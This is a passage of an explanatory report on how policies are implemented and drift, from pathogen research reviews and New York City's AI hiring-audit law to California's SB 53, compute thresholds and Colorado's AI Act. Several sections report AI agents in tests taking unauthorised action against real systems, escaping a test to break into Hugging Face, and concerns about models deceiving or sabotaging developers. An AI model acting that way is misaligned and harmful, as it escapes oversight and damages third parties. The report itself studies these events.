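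Agencies still have trouble listing their uses of AI, the longest-lasting of these duties. In 2026 GAO found that the Small Business Administration had not consistently disclosed how it used AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO advised the agency to write procedures for reporting its uses and to define who was responsible for them, FedScoop (2026) reports, which is very basic advice more than five years after the original order. The work is also growing, as agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 70% more than the year before.

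### Four reviews of dangerous research

In the United States, officials at the agency that funded research on dangerous pathogens also decided which projects needed an extra safety review. Some of this research makes a virus more contagious or more deadly to learn how a pandemic might start. In 2014 the government paused funding for certain experiments of this kind on influenza and two coronavirus diseases. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause with case-by-case review under the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework.

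The funding agency first decided whether a proposal was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use" an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. If so, it referred the proposal to a group of experts from across the department, who weighed the risks and benefits and made a recommendation. The funder did not have to follow the recommendation, and the group could review only the proposals it was sent. In practice, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that pays for most research of this kind, had nearly all the responsibility for referrals.

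The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which coordinates the reviews, lists four projects on its official web page, *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*.

| Referred | Verdict on the enhanced-pathogen work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (two projects) | Acceptable with changes | NIAID released the money in 2019 |
| 2019 | Not acceptable as proposed | NIH funded only the rest of the project |
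| 2024 | Not acceptable as proposed | NIAID funded none of it |

Both of the 2018 projects were first funded in 2013 and had been waiting for the pause to end. The framework therefore produced only two reviews of new projects in roughly its first seven years. The official accounts of the 2019 project also differ. GAO's *High-Risk Research*, an audit published in January 2023, reports that the group found the project acceptable with extra safeguards, and that NIH then funded a revised version without the enhanced pathogens. On either account, the riskiest part did not go ahead.

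Four is a small number, but it is hard to say how many there should have been. The 2014 pause had affected 21 projects. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), from late 2017 to mid-2024 NIH supported 200 to 300 projects and proposals a year that involved dangerous pathogens and toxins on another list. Most would not have met the narrower test for a P3CO review. The framework also excluded naturally occurring pathogens, disease surveillance and vaccine development.

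The low count could mean NIAID's staff missed or avoided cases. The framework never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people would take it to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain. Officials elsewhere in HHS agreed that a clearer definition would help, while NIH officials thought the criteria were good enough. NIAID had a reason to read the criteria narrowly, because its purpose is to support infectious disease research and a referral would delay a project it wanted to fund. But NIAID told staff in its internal guidance to err on the side of referring proposals, which counts against the idea that it set out to avoid reviews.

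The threat of review may also have deterred risky work. When a NIAID committee decided that a proposal needed departmental review, it let the researchers go through with the review, remove or change the risky work, or submit a new proposal. Anyone who removed the work would not appear in the count, even though the policy had achieved its purpose. HHS does not publish how often this happened, so the figure of four doesn't show whether the policy was neglected or effective.

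GAO recommended in 2023 that HHS define a standard for referrals and reveal more about who sat on the review group. HHS had not carried out either recommendation by December 2025. HHS had a reasonable motive for some secrecy, since officials had received threats over this research, but it could have described the members' expertise without naming them.

By then, a broader policy issued in May 2024 was meant to replace the framework. A year later the White House ordered a revision of that policy too, and in June 2025 NIH suspended funding for the research in question until the new rules were ready. The rules came out in July 2026. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that the government will no longer fund "dangerous gain-of-function research". Projects that might fall into that category can still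 receive money after a review by their own institution, the federal government and an independent body that serves all agencies. Agencies had 120 days, until November 2026, to issue guidance.

The independent body addresses one criticism of the old system, that the funder made the final decision. But universities and other research institutions now make the first decision, and must check all their life sciences research, proposed and under way, against the new criteria. These include whether a project has a "substantial risk" of certain outcomes and could have "significant negative societal consequences". If Lipsky's theory holds, a small university committee that has to apply such vague criteria to hundreds of projects will write a checklist, which will in practice become the policy. The penalties include up to five years without federal funding, so committees may also refer or discourage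 harmless work to protect themselves. NIAID's staff faced no comparable risk if they decided not to refer a proposal.

### The officials who oversee frontier AI

Bodies that oversee frontier AI need staff who understand the models, but governments have struggled to hire such people. Lawrence and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of people who completed doctorates in machine learning in 2020 went into industry and less than 2% into government. Skilled staff matter more here than in most regulation because regulators get much of their information about a model from the company that built it.

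Testing the models is demanding work. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people 19 times across ten of its test runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). An institute with too few people to supervise such tests would have to run fewer of them or accept more accidents.

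Funding for this work is not secure everywhere. The EU's AI Office will have to compete for its "adequate resources" in each budget. Large developers pay the costs of New York's office, so it is better protected if the legislature loses interest, but the developers also have a direct reason to complain about its size.

Officials need the power to use what they learn, as well as staff and money. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that matter to the AI market but have no frontier developer of their own. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Four in five of the bodies involved had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI had the power to act on their findings. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

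In most of these places, an evaluator who finds a dangerous capability can therefore only report it and try to persuade the company to respond. Persuasion may work, and a study of legal texts would not show whether it does. But hiring more evaluators will not give them the power to require a response.

The EU's AI Office has strong powers, so its officials face the choices that Lipsky described. They have sent out their first requests for information and must now decide whose answers to check and whose to accept without checking. The largest developers, whose models probably carry the most risk, are also best able to make checking slow and expensive.

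## How do organisations comply on paper and keep their conduct?

If an official checks only that a report has arrived, as the dam engineers did, dam owners have good reason to send reports but little reason to repair dams. In symbolic compliance, an organisation adopts the documents and offices a rule calls for but keeps the conduct the rule was meant to change. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed a leading account of it from American law against discrimination at work. She asked what employers do once they have to obey a law, whereas Murray Edelman had described laws that reassure the public.

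### How a policy becomes proof of compliance

Lauren Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) traces a process that begins with vague law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, but does not describe what a fair employer must do. Employers feared lawsuits, and their lawyers and personnel managers advised them to adopt a written anti-discrimination policy, an equal opportunity office and a complaints procedure. Other employers copied these measures, until it looked careless not to have them.

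Personnel staff then interpreted the law in terms of their own work, a process Lauren Edelman calls managerialization. Suppose an employee complains that a supervisor never promotes black staff. The complaints office might treat this as a personality clash and send the supervisor on a training course. That could end the dispute without anyone finding out whether the supervisor discriminated.

If the employee sues, the employer shows the court its policy and complaints procedure. A judge can read a policy much more easily than she can reconstruct a promotion decision. Judges came to accept such policies and offices as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking how well they worked. Employers thus helped set the standard that courts applied to them. *Laurie Edelman scholarship and mentorship in action* warns against inferring compliance "from the presence of ineffective symbolic structures".

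Symbolic compliance doesn't require bad faith. The personnel manager may believe in the policy, and some equal opportunity offices do change who gets hired, especially if they can see pay records and the chief executive supports them. An observer therefore can't use the theory to determine whether a particular office is a façade, and needs a measure of conduct that doesn't depend on the office's own paperwork. Symbolic compliance is most likely where the law is ambiguous, nobody has a clear measure of results, and lawyers or consultants interpret the rules for everyone else, and many rules on AI meet all three conditions.

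### Whom does New York City's hiring law cover?

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 on 5 July 2023. The law applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool", such as software that scores job applicants. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish information about the audit and tell candidates about the tool, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The law does not ban biased tools. Its supporters hoped that applicants would avoid employers with bad audit results, and that employers would then demand fairer software.

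The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the department that enforces the law narrowed this phrase to three situations: the tool's output is the only factor in the decision, it counts for more than any other factor, or it overrules conclusions drawn from other factors.

Suppose two firms rent the same scoring software. One invites the ten applicants with the highest scores to interview, so the law applies. The other gives the score a weight of 30% and a recruiter's opinion 70%, so it is exempt. The recruiter may agree with the score every time, but applicants can't see the weights or how often the recruiter agrees. The firm decides for itself whether the law applies, so an employer can "unilaterally opt out", as the lawyer Reid Skibell told Law360. Nobody outside the firm has a formal way to challenge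 its decision.

### What did employers publish?

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 Cornell University students, who looked for the required documents in October and November 2023. Each student had up to 30 minutes per employer to search its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, about as long as a determined job seeker might spend. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

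Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report, 13 had posted a notice for applicants, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

The percentages are hard to generalise to other employers. The researchers drew their sample mainly from firms that hire Cornell graduates, and they deliberately included firms they already knew had posted audits. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. But *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) also cites a low count, 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

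About 95% of these employers posted no audit, but Wright and colleagues say this does not show that they broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, may be waiting for an auditor, or may have kept its audit private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether the employer has done anything wrong. Researchers can count the employers that comply but can't calculate a compliance rate, because they don't know how many employers the law covers.

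Twenty-six employers replied to the researchers' emails, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them, which may have been right in every case. Another said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. That employer changed its conduct, but applicants benefited only if its human recruiters were less biased than the software.

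Lauren Edelman's account explains the employers' freedom to interpret the law, but it would lead us to expect many audit reports. Anti-discrimination policies spread because they protected employers in court, whereas an audit report may give a rejected applicant evidence for a lawsuit.

### When a measure becomes a target

The audits report an "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.70. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination that deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, but an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 risks a discrimination case under federal law. Such a case can cost far more than the city's fines, which cannot exceed $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, so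 a cautious lawyer might advise the employer not to publish the ratio.

The social scientist Donald Campbell and the economist Charles Goodhart each observed that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it to make decisions. This is because the people being judged can change the number without changing what it is supposed to measure.

Suppose 20 employers audit their tools. Twelve tools have a ratio of 0.70 and eight have a ratio of 0.90, so the average is 0.78 and 60% fall below 0.8. If 11 of the 12 employers with low ratios decide not to publish, the public sees nine audits. The average ratio in those nine is 0.88 and only one is below 0.8, so hiring looks much fairer even though no employer has changed its tool.

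The published audits in New York seem to fit this pattern. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then refused to post it. One employer outside the sample had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may also have stopped using the tool.

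This evidence suggests that employers hid bad results, but Wright and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove they did. Employers with fairer tools may be more willing to obey the law. Some of the ratios may also be wrong. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors could also leave out any racial or ethnic group that made up less than 2% of the data, and the published reports omitted a fifth of their ratios for this reason.

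### The Comptroller's audit

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years. So few complaints are weak evidence that employers were behaving well, since rejected applicants rarely know that software played a part in the decision. Complaining could also be difficult. When the auditors made 12 test calls to the city's 311 line, operators sent only three to the right place. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the department found one problem in its review of 32 companies, while the auditors found at least 17.

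Twelve calls are a small sample, but the difference between one problem and 17 is hard to dismiss. It also shows that an official who looks carefully can find out more than the students did, even under a law that leaves so much room for interpretation.

The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, DCI Consulting expects this to lead to stricter enforcement, which would benefit DCI because it sells bias audits. Better handling of complaints will not help an applicant if the employer can still decide that its tool is exempt. The department wrote the three-part definition itself, so it could try to tighten the definition without a new law.

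The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. If the study measures hiring itself, it could provide the evidence on outcomes that the published audits lack.

### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

In July 2023 seven AI companies also made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

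*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

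| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% is possible. The other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, so the average could not have been above 21%.

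These scores measure what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. A company may guard its model weights well but have good reasons to say little about it. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. Some high scores are also poor evidence of what companies do. The average for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92%, partly because companies without image or sound models received full marks. Meta's partnership with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

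The study also cannot show that the promises changed the companies' conduct. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilling them and require companies to publish what they have done.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made further promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The central one was to have a safety framework of the kind SB 53 now requires. Wang and colleagues did not score these commitments. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to find out whether the company follows it.

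### California's SB 53 in its first year

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all published frameworks before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so the existence of these frameworks is weak evidence of the law's effect. Whether developers follow them matters more.

The first public accusation came within six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop any model with that rating from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

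OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. But OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

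OpenAI's reading may be correct, but the company wrote the rule, interpreted it, and chose the tests it used to show that the rule did not apply. An employer under Local Law 144 has similar freedom when it decides that its software does not "substantially assist" a recruiter. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

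The Midas Project could not sue OpenAI under SB 53 over its accusation. According to the National Law Review, the act gives private parties no right to sue over noncompliance, so enforcement depends on the state's attorney general. That office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said at about the same time that it was too soon to judge the law.

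California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack in which its AI agents escaped from a test in July and broke into Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape in the preceding weeks, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these were not all confirmed attacks.

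The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the same grounds, and neither mentions SB 53. Bonta may have preferred the older laws because they offer stronger remedies. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, whereas SB 53 mainly provides for fines. It is also unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack. None of the news reports mentions an injury, so this may depend on its clause about models that deceive their developers.

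OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A coalition of 15 states is also pressing the company over the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. No court has yet ruled on California's claims.

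ZwillGen explains that the yearly incident summaries due from 2027 will contain only anonymous totals. Readers may therefore learn how many incidents developers reported but not which developers reported them.

### What can paper duties achieve?

A duty to write things down can still affect conduct, because it creates records that an investigator can later compare with what a company did. Under SB 53, a developer may remove trade secrets and security details from a published document, but it must explain the removal and keep the full text for five years. Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Part of the danger from such models arises before the public can use them. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came from a model that OpenAI was testing.

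Paper duties also give employees a reason to ask awkward questions. An employee who has to describe how the company tests for sabotage needs someone to show her the tests. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage risk if they report a serious danger or a breach of the act. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns and update them every month on what has happened. If such an employee alleges retaliation, the burden of proof shifts to the employer. However, an engineer who notices a danger while doing other work may not qualify for protection.

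A published promise can also become grounds for a lawsuit. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. If the court agrees, OpenAI will be liable partly because of what it told the public. SB 53 should make such cases easier to bring, since large developers can no longer avoid them by publishing nothing. The act separately penalises materially false statements about compliance.

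But companies can respond to that risk by promising less. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex gives every developer's lawyers a reason to remove firm commitments from the next version of a framework, and SB 53 allows a developer to revise its framework as long as it publishes and explains the change. A vaguer framework would be easier to obey and would give a court less to enforce. SB 53 does have one clear advantage over Local Law 144, which is that coverage depends on a developer's computing power and revenue. An investigator can check both against records, so a large developer would find it much harder to declare itself exempt.

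## How does a policy lose its effect after it has been adopted?

Even a rule that companies cannot easily evade may stop working as conditions change. Suppose a legislature sets a minimum wage of $10 an hour and prices then rise by 3% a year. After ten years the wage buys what $7.44 bought at the start, and after twenty years what $5.54 bought. The wage loses this value even if every employer obeys the law and nobody votes to weaken it.

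A policy can lose its effect through policy drift, when the world changes but the policy's text stays the same. It can also lose its effect more openly, when a legislature rewrites a law or a new president cancels an order.

### Drift in American health insurance

In the 1990s most researchers thought that American social programmes had survived conservative attempts to cut them, because the laws had changed little. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, the political scientist Jacob Hacker (2004) largely agreed about the laws, but concluded that they protected people against illness and loss of income much less than before.

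His clearest case is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), a law mainly about pensions. A clause that hardly anyone noticed when it passed stopped states from regulating health plans that employers financed themselves. At the time, most employers bought cover from insurers, which the states regulated and which spread the cost of illness across many firms. After 1974 many large firms began paying their employees' medical bills directly, which let them escape the states' rules and stop sharing the costs of other firms' sick workers. Small firms could not safely do the same, and insurers had more reason to avoid customers who were likely to fall ill.

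Between 1979 and 1998, the share of workers with health insurance from their own employer fell from 66% to 54%. Among the lowest-paid fifth of workers, it fell from almost 42% to just over 26%. The 1974 clause repeatedly hindered states that wanted to extend cover, and employers and their political allies only had to prevent Congress from changing it.

Opponents of a programme need enough votes to abolish it, but they can let it drift just by blocking updates, which is easier in a system with many veto players. Hacker treats the defeat of President Bill Clinton's health reform in the 1990s as one of the most important decisions of the period, although a count of changes in the law would omit it.

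The figures do not show how much of the decline came from blocked reforms. Hacker's main explanation is medical costs, which rose much faster than wages, and unions were also losing members. State regulation might have slowed the decline without stopping it. Hacker also accepts that drift can be accidental. To show that it is deliberate, a researcher needs evidence that someone proposed an update and someone else blocked it, as happened with ERISA.

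### Four kinds of gradual change

James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, place drift among four ways in which rules change.

| Kind of change | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace old ones | Markets gradually take over from state control in China |
| Layering | Somebody adds new rules beside the old ones | A school system starts to offer vouchers |
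| Drift | The rules stay the same while conditions change | Japan's ruling party left electoral districts alone as voters moved to the cities |
| Conversion | People use the old rules for a new purpose | The YMCA turned from religious work to general community work |

Mahoney and Thelen expect the kind of change to depend on how easily defenders of the existing rules can veto changes and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing the rules. They adapted this scheme from Hacker, but their predictions differ from his for every combination of these two conditions.

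| Veto over change | Discretion in the rules | Hacker expects | Mahoney and Thelen expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Low | Drift | Layering |
| Strong | High | Conversion | Drift |
| Weak | Low | Layering | Displacement |
| Weak | High | Formal revision or repeal | Conversion |

Hacker's predictions differ from Mahoney and Thelen's partly because they define a veto differently. Hacker considers only obstacles to changing the law, so he expects reformers who can't change it to reinterpret it instead. Mahoney and Thelen assume that a strong veto player can also block a new interpretation. Hacker's version fits the minimum wage better, because a figure of $10 leaves no room for interpretation but still drifts. It arguably also fits the Japanese districts better, because a boundary on a map leaves officials very little discretion. Given this disagreement, the four categories are more useful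 for describing a change than for predicting one.

Gradual change can also make a policy stronger. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress created in the Civil Rights Act of 1964, was weak at first because its supporters had to compromise to get it approved. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts interpreted the law broadly. Mahoney and Thelen describe the result as one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. Lauren Edelman's research on the same act is much more critical of the courts, so this success was at best uneven.

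### Which reforms last?

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examined reforms in taxation, farm subsidies, airlines and other fields. The reforms that lasted had broken up the old arrangement of agencies and interest groups and created new interests that supported the reform.

When Congress deregulated American airlines in 1978, it also provided for the abolition of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had protected them from competition. This helped deregulation last, because airlines that wanted their protection back no longer had an agency to ask for it.

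The Tax Reform Act of 1986, which was supposed to simplify taxes and remove special exemptions, unravelled. Patashnik and Julian Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), explain that Congress kept its old procedures for passing tax bills, so lobbyists could return and ask for new exemptions. Even President George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the reform passed, pushed for new corporate tax breaks.

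Airline deregulation lasted even though each passenger gained too little from it to organise in its defence. A reform can therefore last without organised beneficiaries if its opponents lose the institution they relied on. Beneficiaries still help, and they appear sooner if the benefits start sooner. Workers began paying the Social Security tax in 1937, but retirement benefits were not due to start until 1942. The programme was losing popularity to a rival scheme offering immediate payments, so in 1939 Congress moved the first benefits forward to 1940 and made them more generous.

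Legislators can repeal even a reform that they passed by a large majority. In 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly for a law that expanded Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, and charged richer pensioners up to $800 more for it. Opponents falsely claimed that every pensioner would pay the full $800, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

Such reversals are the exception. Patashnik and Zelizer cite an estimate that a new federal spending programme has a 1% chance of ending in each of its first ten years, so about 90% of programmes would last ten years. That figure includes any programmes that have drifted but still exist.

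Laws on AI risk face the same difficulty as airline deregulation, because nobody can identify the people who would have been hurt in an accident that did not happen. The Illinois audit requirement may be an exception, since auditors who earn money from it will have a reason to defend it.

### How a compute threshold ages

A compute threshold is especially likely to drift because it is a fixed number in a fast-changing field. Suppose a model needs 10^26 training operations to reach some dangerous capability, and this much computation costs $100 million. Suppose also that better methods cut the operations needed by two-thirds every year, and that the price of computation halves every two years.

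| Year | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations needed for the dangerous capability | Cost of that capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10^26 | $100 million |
| 2 | $50 million | 1.1 × 10^25 | $5.6 million |
| 4 | $25 million | 1.2 × 10^24 | $310,000 |
| 6 | $12.5 million | 1.4 × 10^23 | $17,000 |

By year 4, many more companies can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, so a law with that threshold covers many more models. But it misses any developer that reaches the dangerous capability with the new methods, which now take about an eightieth as much computation as was needed before.

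The law then covers too many models if legislators wanted to watch only the few most advanced developers. If they were worried about the capability itself, it doesn't, because every model above the threshold is at least as worrying as before, but officials have more models to check.

The example's threefold yearly gain is a low estimate. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that now takes 10^26 operations would therefore fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 in just over two years at the low end of that range, and in about seven months at the high end. Estimates this far apart are a poor basis for setting a lasting threshold.

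The number of models above the EU's threshold is also growing. The research group Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models probably trained with at least 10^25 operations. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to handle many models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it would shorten the list but miss more of the efficient models.

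Developers can also add capability after the main training run by letting a model reason for longer, or by having it produce many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at the point of use, suggests that a model that makes repeated attempts may need only 10^24 training operations to reach a capability that takes 10^26 in a model that answers in one pass. The lower figure is 1% of the threshold in the American state laws. Developers can also reuse parts of an existing model or fine-tune one (train it further on a narrower task). Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The same paper quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

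The best defence of compute thresholds is that the alternatives are harder to use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that regulators can count operations objectively and act early. A developer can estimate how much computation a model will need before training begins, but nobody can test the model's capabilities until it exists. This is a good reason to use a threshold to decide which models to examine more closely, but a weaker reason to assume that the models below it are safe.

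Legislators can reduce drift by letting another body update the threshold. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold and add other criteria through a delegated act, which does not need the full legislative procedure. In California, a state department can only recommend a change, so an update needs a new law that every veto player agrees to.

Even the Commission's power prevents drift only if the Commission uses it, and companies have an interest in whether the number rises or falls. Writers on technology call the growing gap between fast innovation and slow legal change the "pacing problem", a term that Liu (2026) explains in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*. Hacker's work suggests also asking who benefits from the delay.

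Lowering the threshold will not help indefinitely. *The Closing Window* argues that governing AI through computation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### Colorado replaces its AI Act

Colorado's AI Act did not have time to drift. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, and legislators replaced it before it took effect. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) calls the original the first comprehensive state law on AI. It applied to businesses that used "high-risk" AI systems in important decisions about employment, housing, healthcare, insurance, education and financial services. They would have had to:

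- run a programme to manage the risks,
- assess the system's impact every year,
- inform consumers, and
- take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by the system.

Industry objected strongly, and Polis had reservations too. In 2025 legislators postponed the act's start from February to June 2026 to allow time for revisions, but they could not agree on any that year. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state in federal court, and the US Department of Justice joined the challenge. On 14 May, before any court had ruled on the dispute, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

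*Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes the new law as "notice-based", meaning that it relies mainly on telling people about the use of AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says the rewrite removes "many important safety and testing requirements". EPIC campaigns for stricter rules, but its description fits the change from a law that required yearly assessments and reasonable care to one based on notice.

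Suppose a bank's software wrongly rejects loan applicants from one ethnic group. The original act would have made the bank check for the problem every year, even if nobody complained. A notice tells an applicant that software was involved, but leaves it to her to suspect discrimination and act on it. New York City's hiring law also depended largely on complaints, and very few came.

In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, this was displacement. Patashnik's work helps explain why it was so easy. Businesses could already estimate what the original act would cost them, but no tenant or job applicant had yet benefited from it. Congress strengthened Social Security by paying people sooner. Colorado instead postponed its act, which gave opponents more time and the act no chance to win supporters. The EU runs the same risk by postponing its high-risk duties.

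The original act might also have worked badly. Its requirements never took effect, so there is no evidence of how many discriminatory systems the yearly assessments would have caught, or whether businesses would have treated the assessments as a formality.

### What survived Executive Order 14110?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI in October 2023. It required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also gave federal agencies tasks that led them to name chief AI officers and publish plans. President Trump rescinded the order on the day he took office in January 2025. An executive order has very little protection against a change of government because a new president can cancel it without Congress's approval.

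The duty to report large training runs ended with the order. Some of the agencies' duties, such as listing their AI uses, survived in the replacement rules of April 2025. The lists began under an order Trump signed in 2020, which may have made them easier to keep.

Soon after the order, the Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. The institute also survived, though Trump's officials renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is voluntary. A draft bill in the House of Representatives would establish the centre in law and give it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A later president would then find it much harder to abolish the centre.

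The three state laws on frontier AI and a federal bill of July 2026 also use the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, although the order itself is no longer in force. If methods have become three times more efficient each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 took about 4 × 10^24 three years later. By the time the new laws adopted the threshold, it therefore probably already corresponded to greater capability than it did when the order set it.

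### Could federal law override the states?

Federal law can pre-empt, or override, state law on the same subject, as ERISA did for employers' health plans. In 2025, a budget bill in Congress would have pre-empted state AI laws with a ten-year moratorium. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

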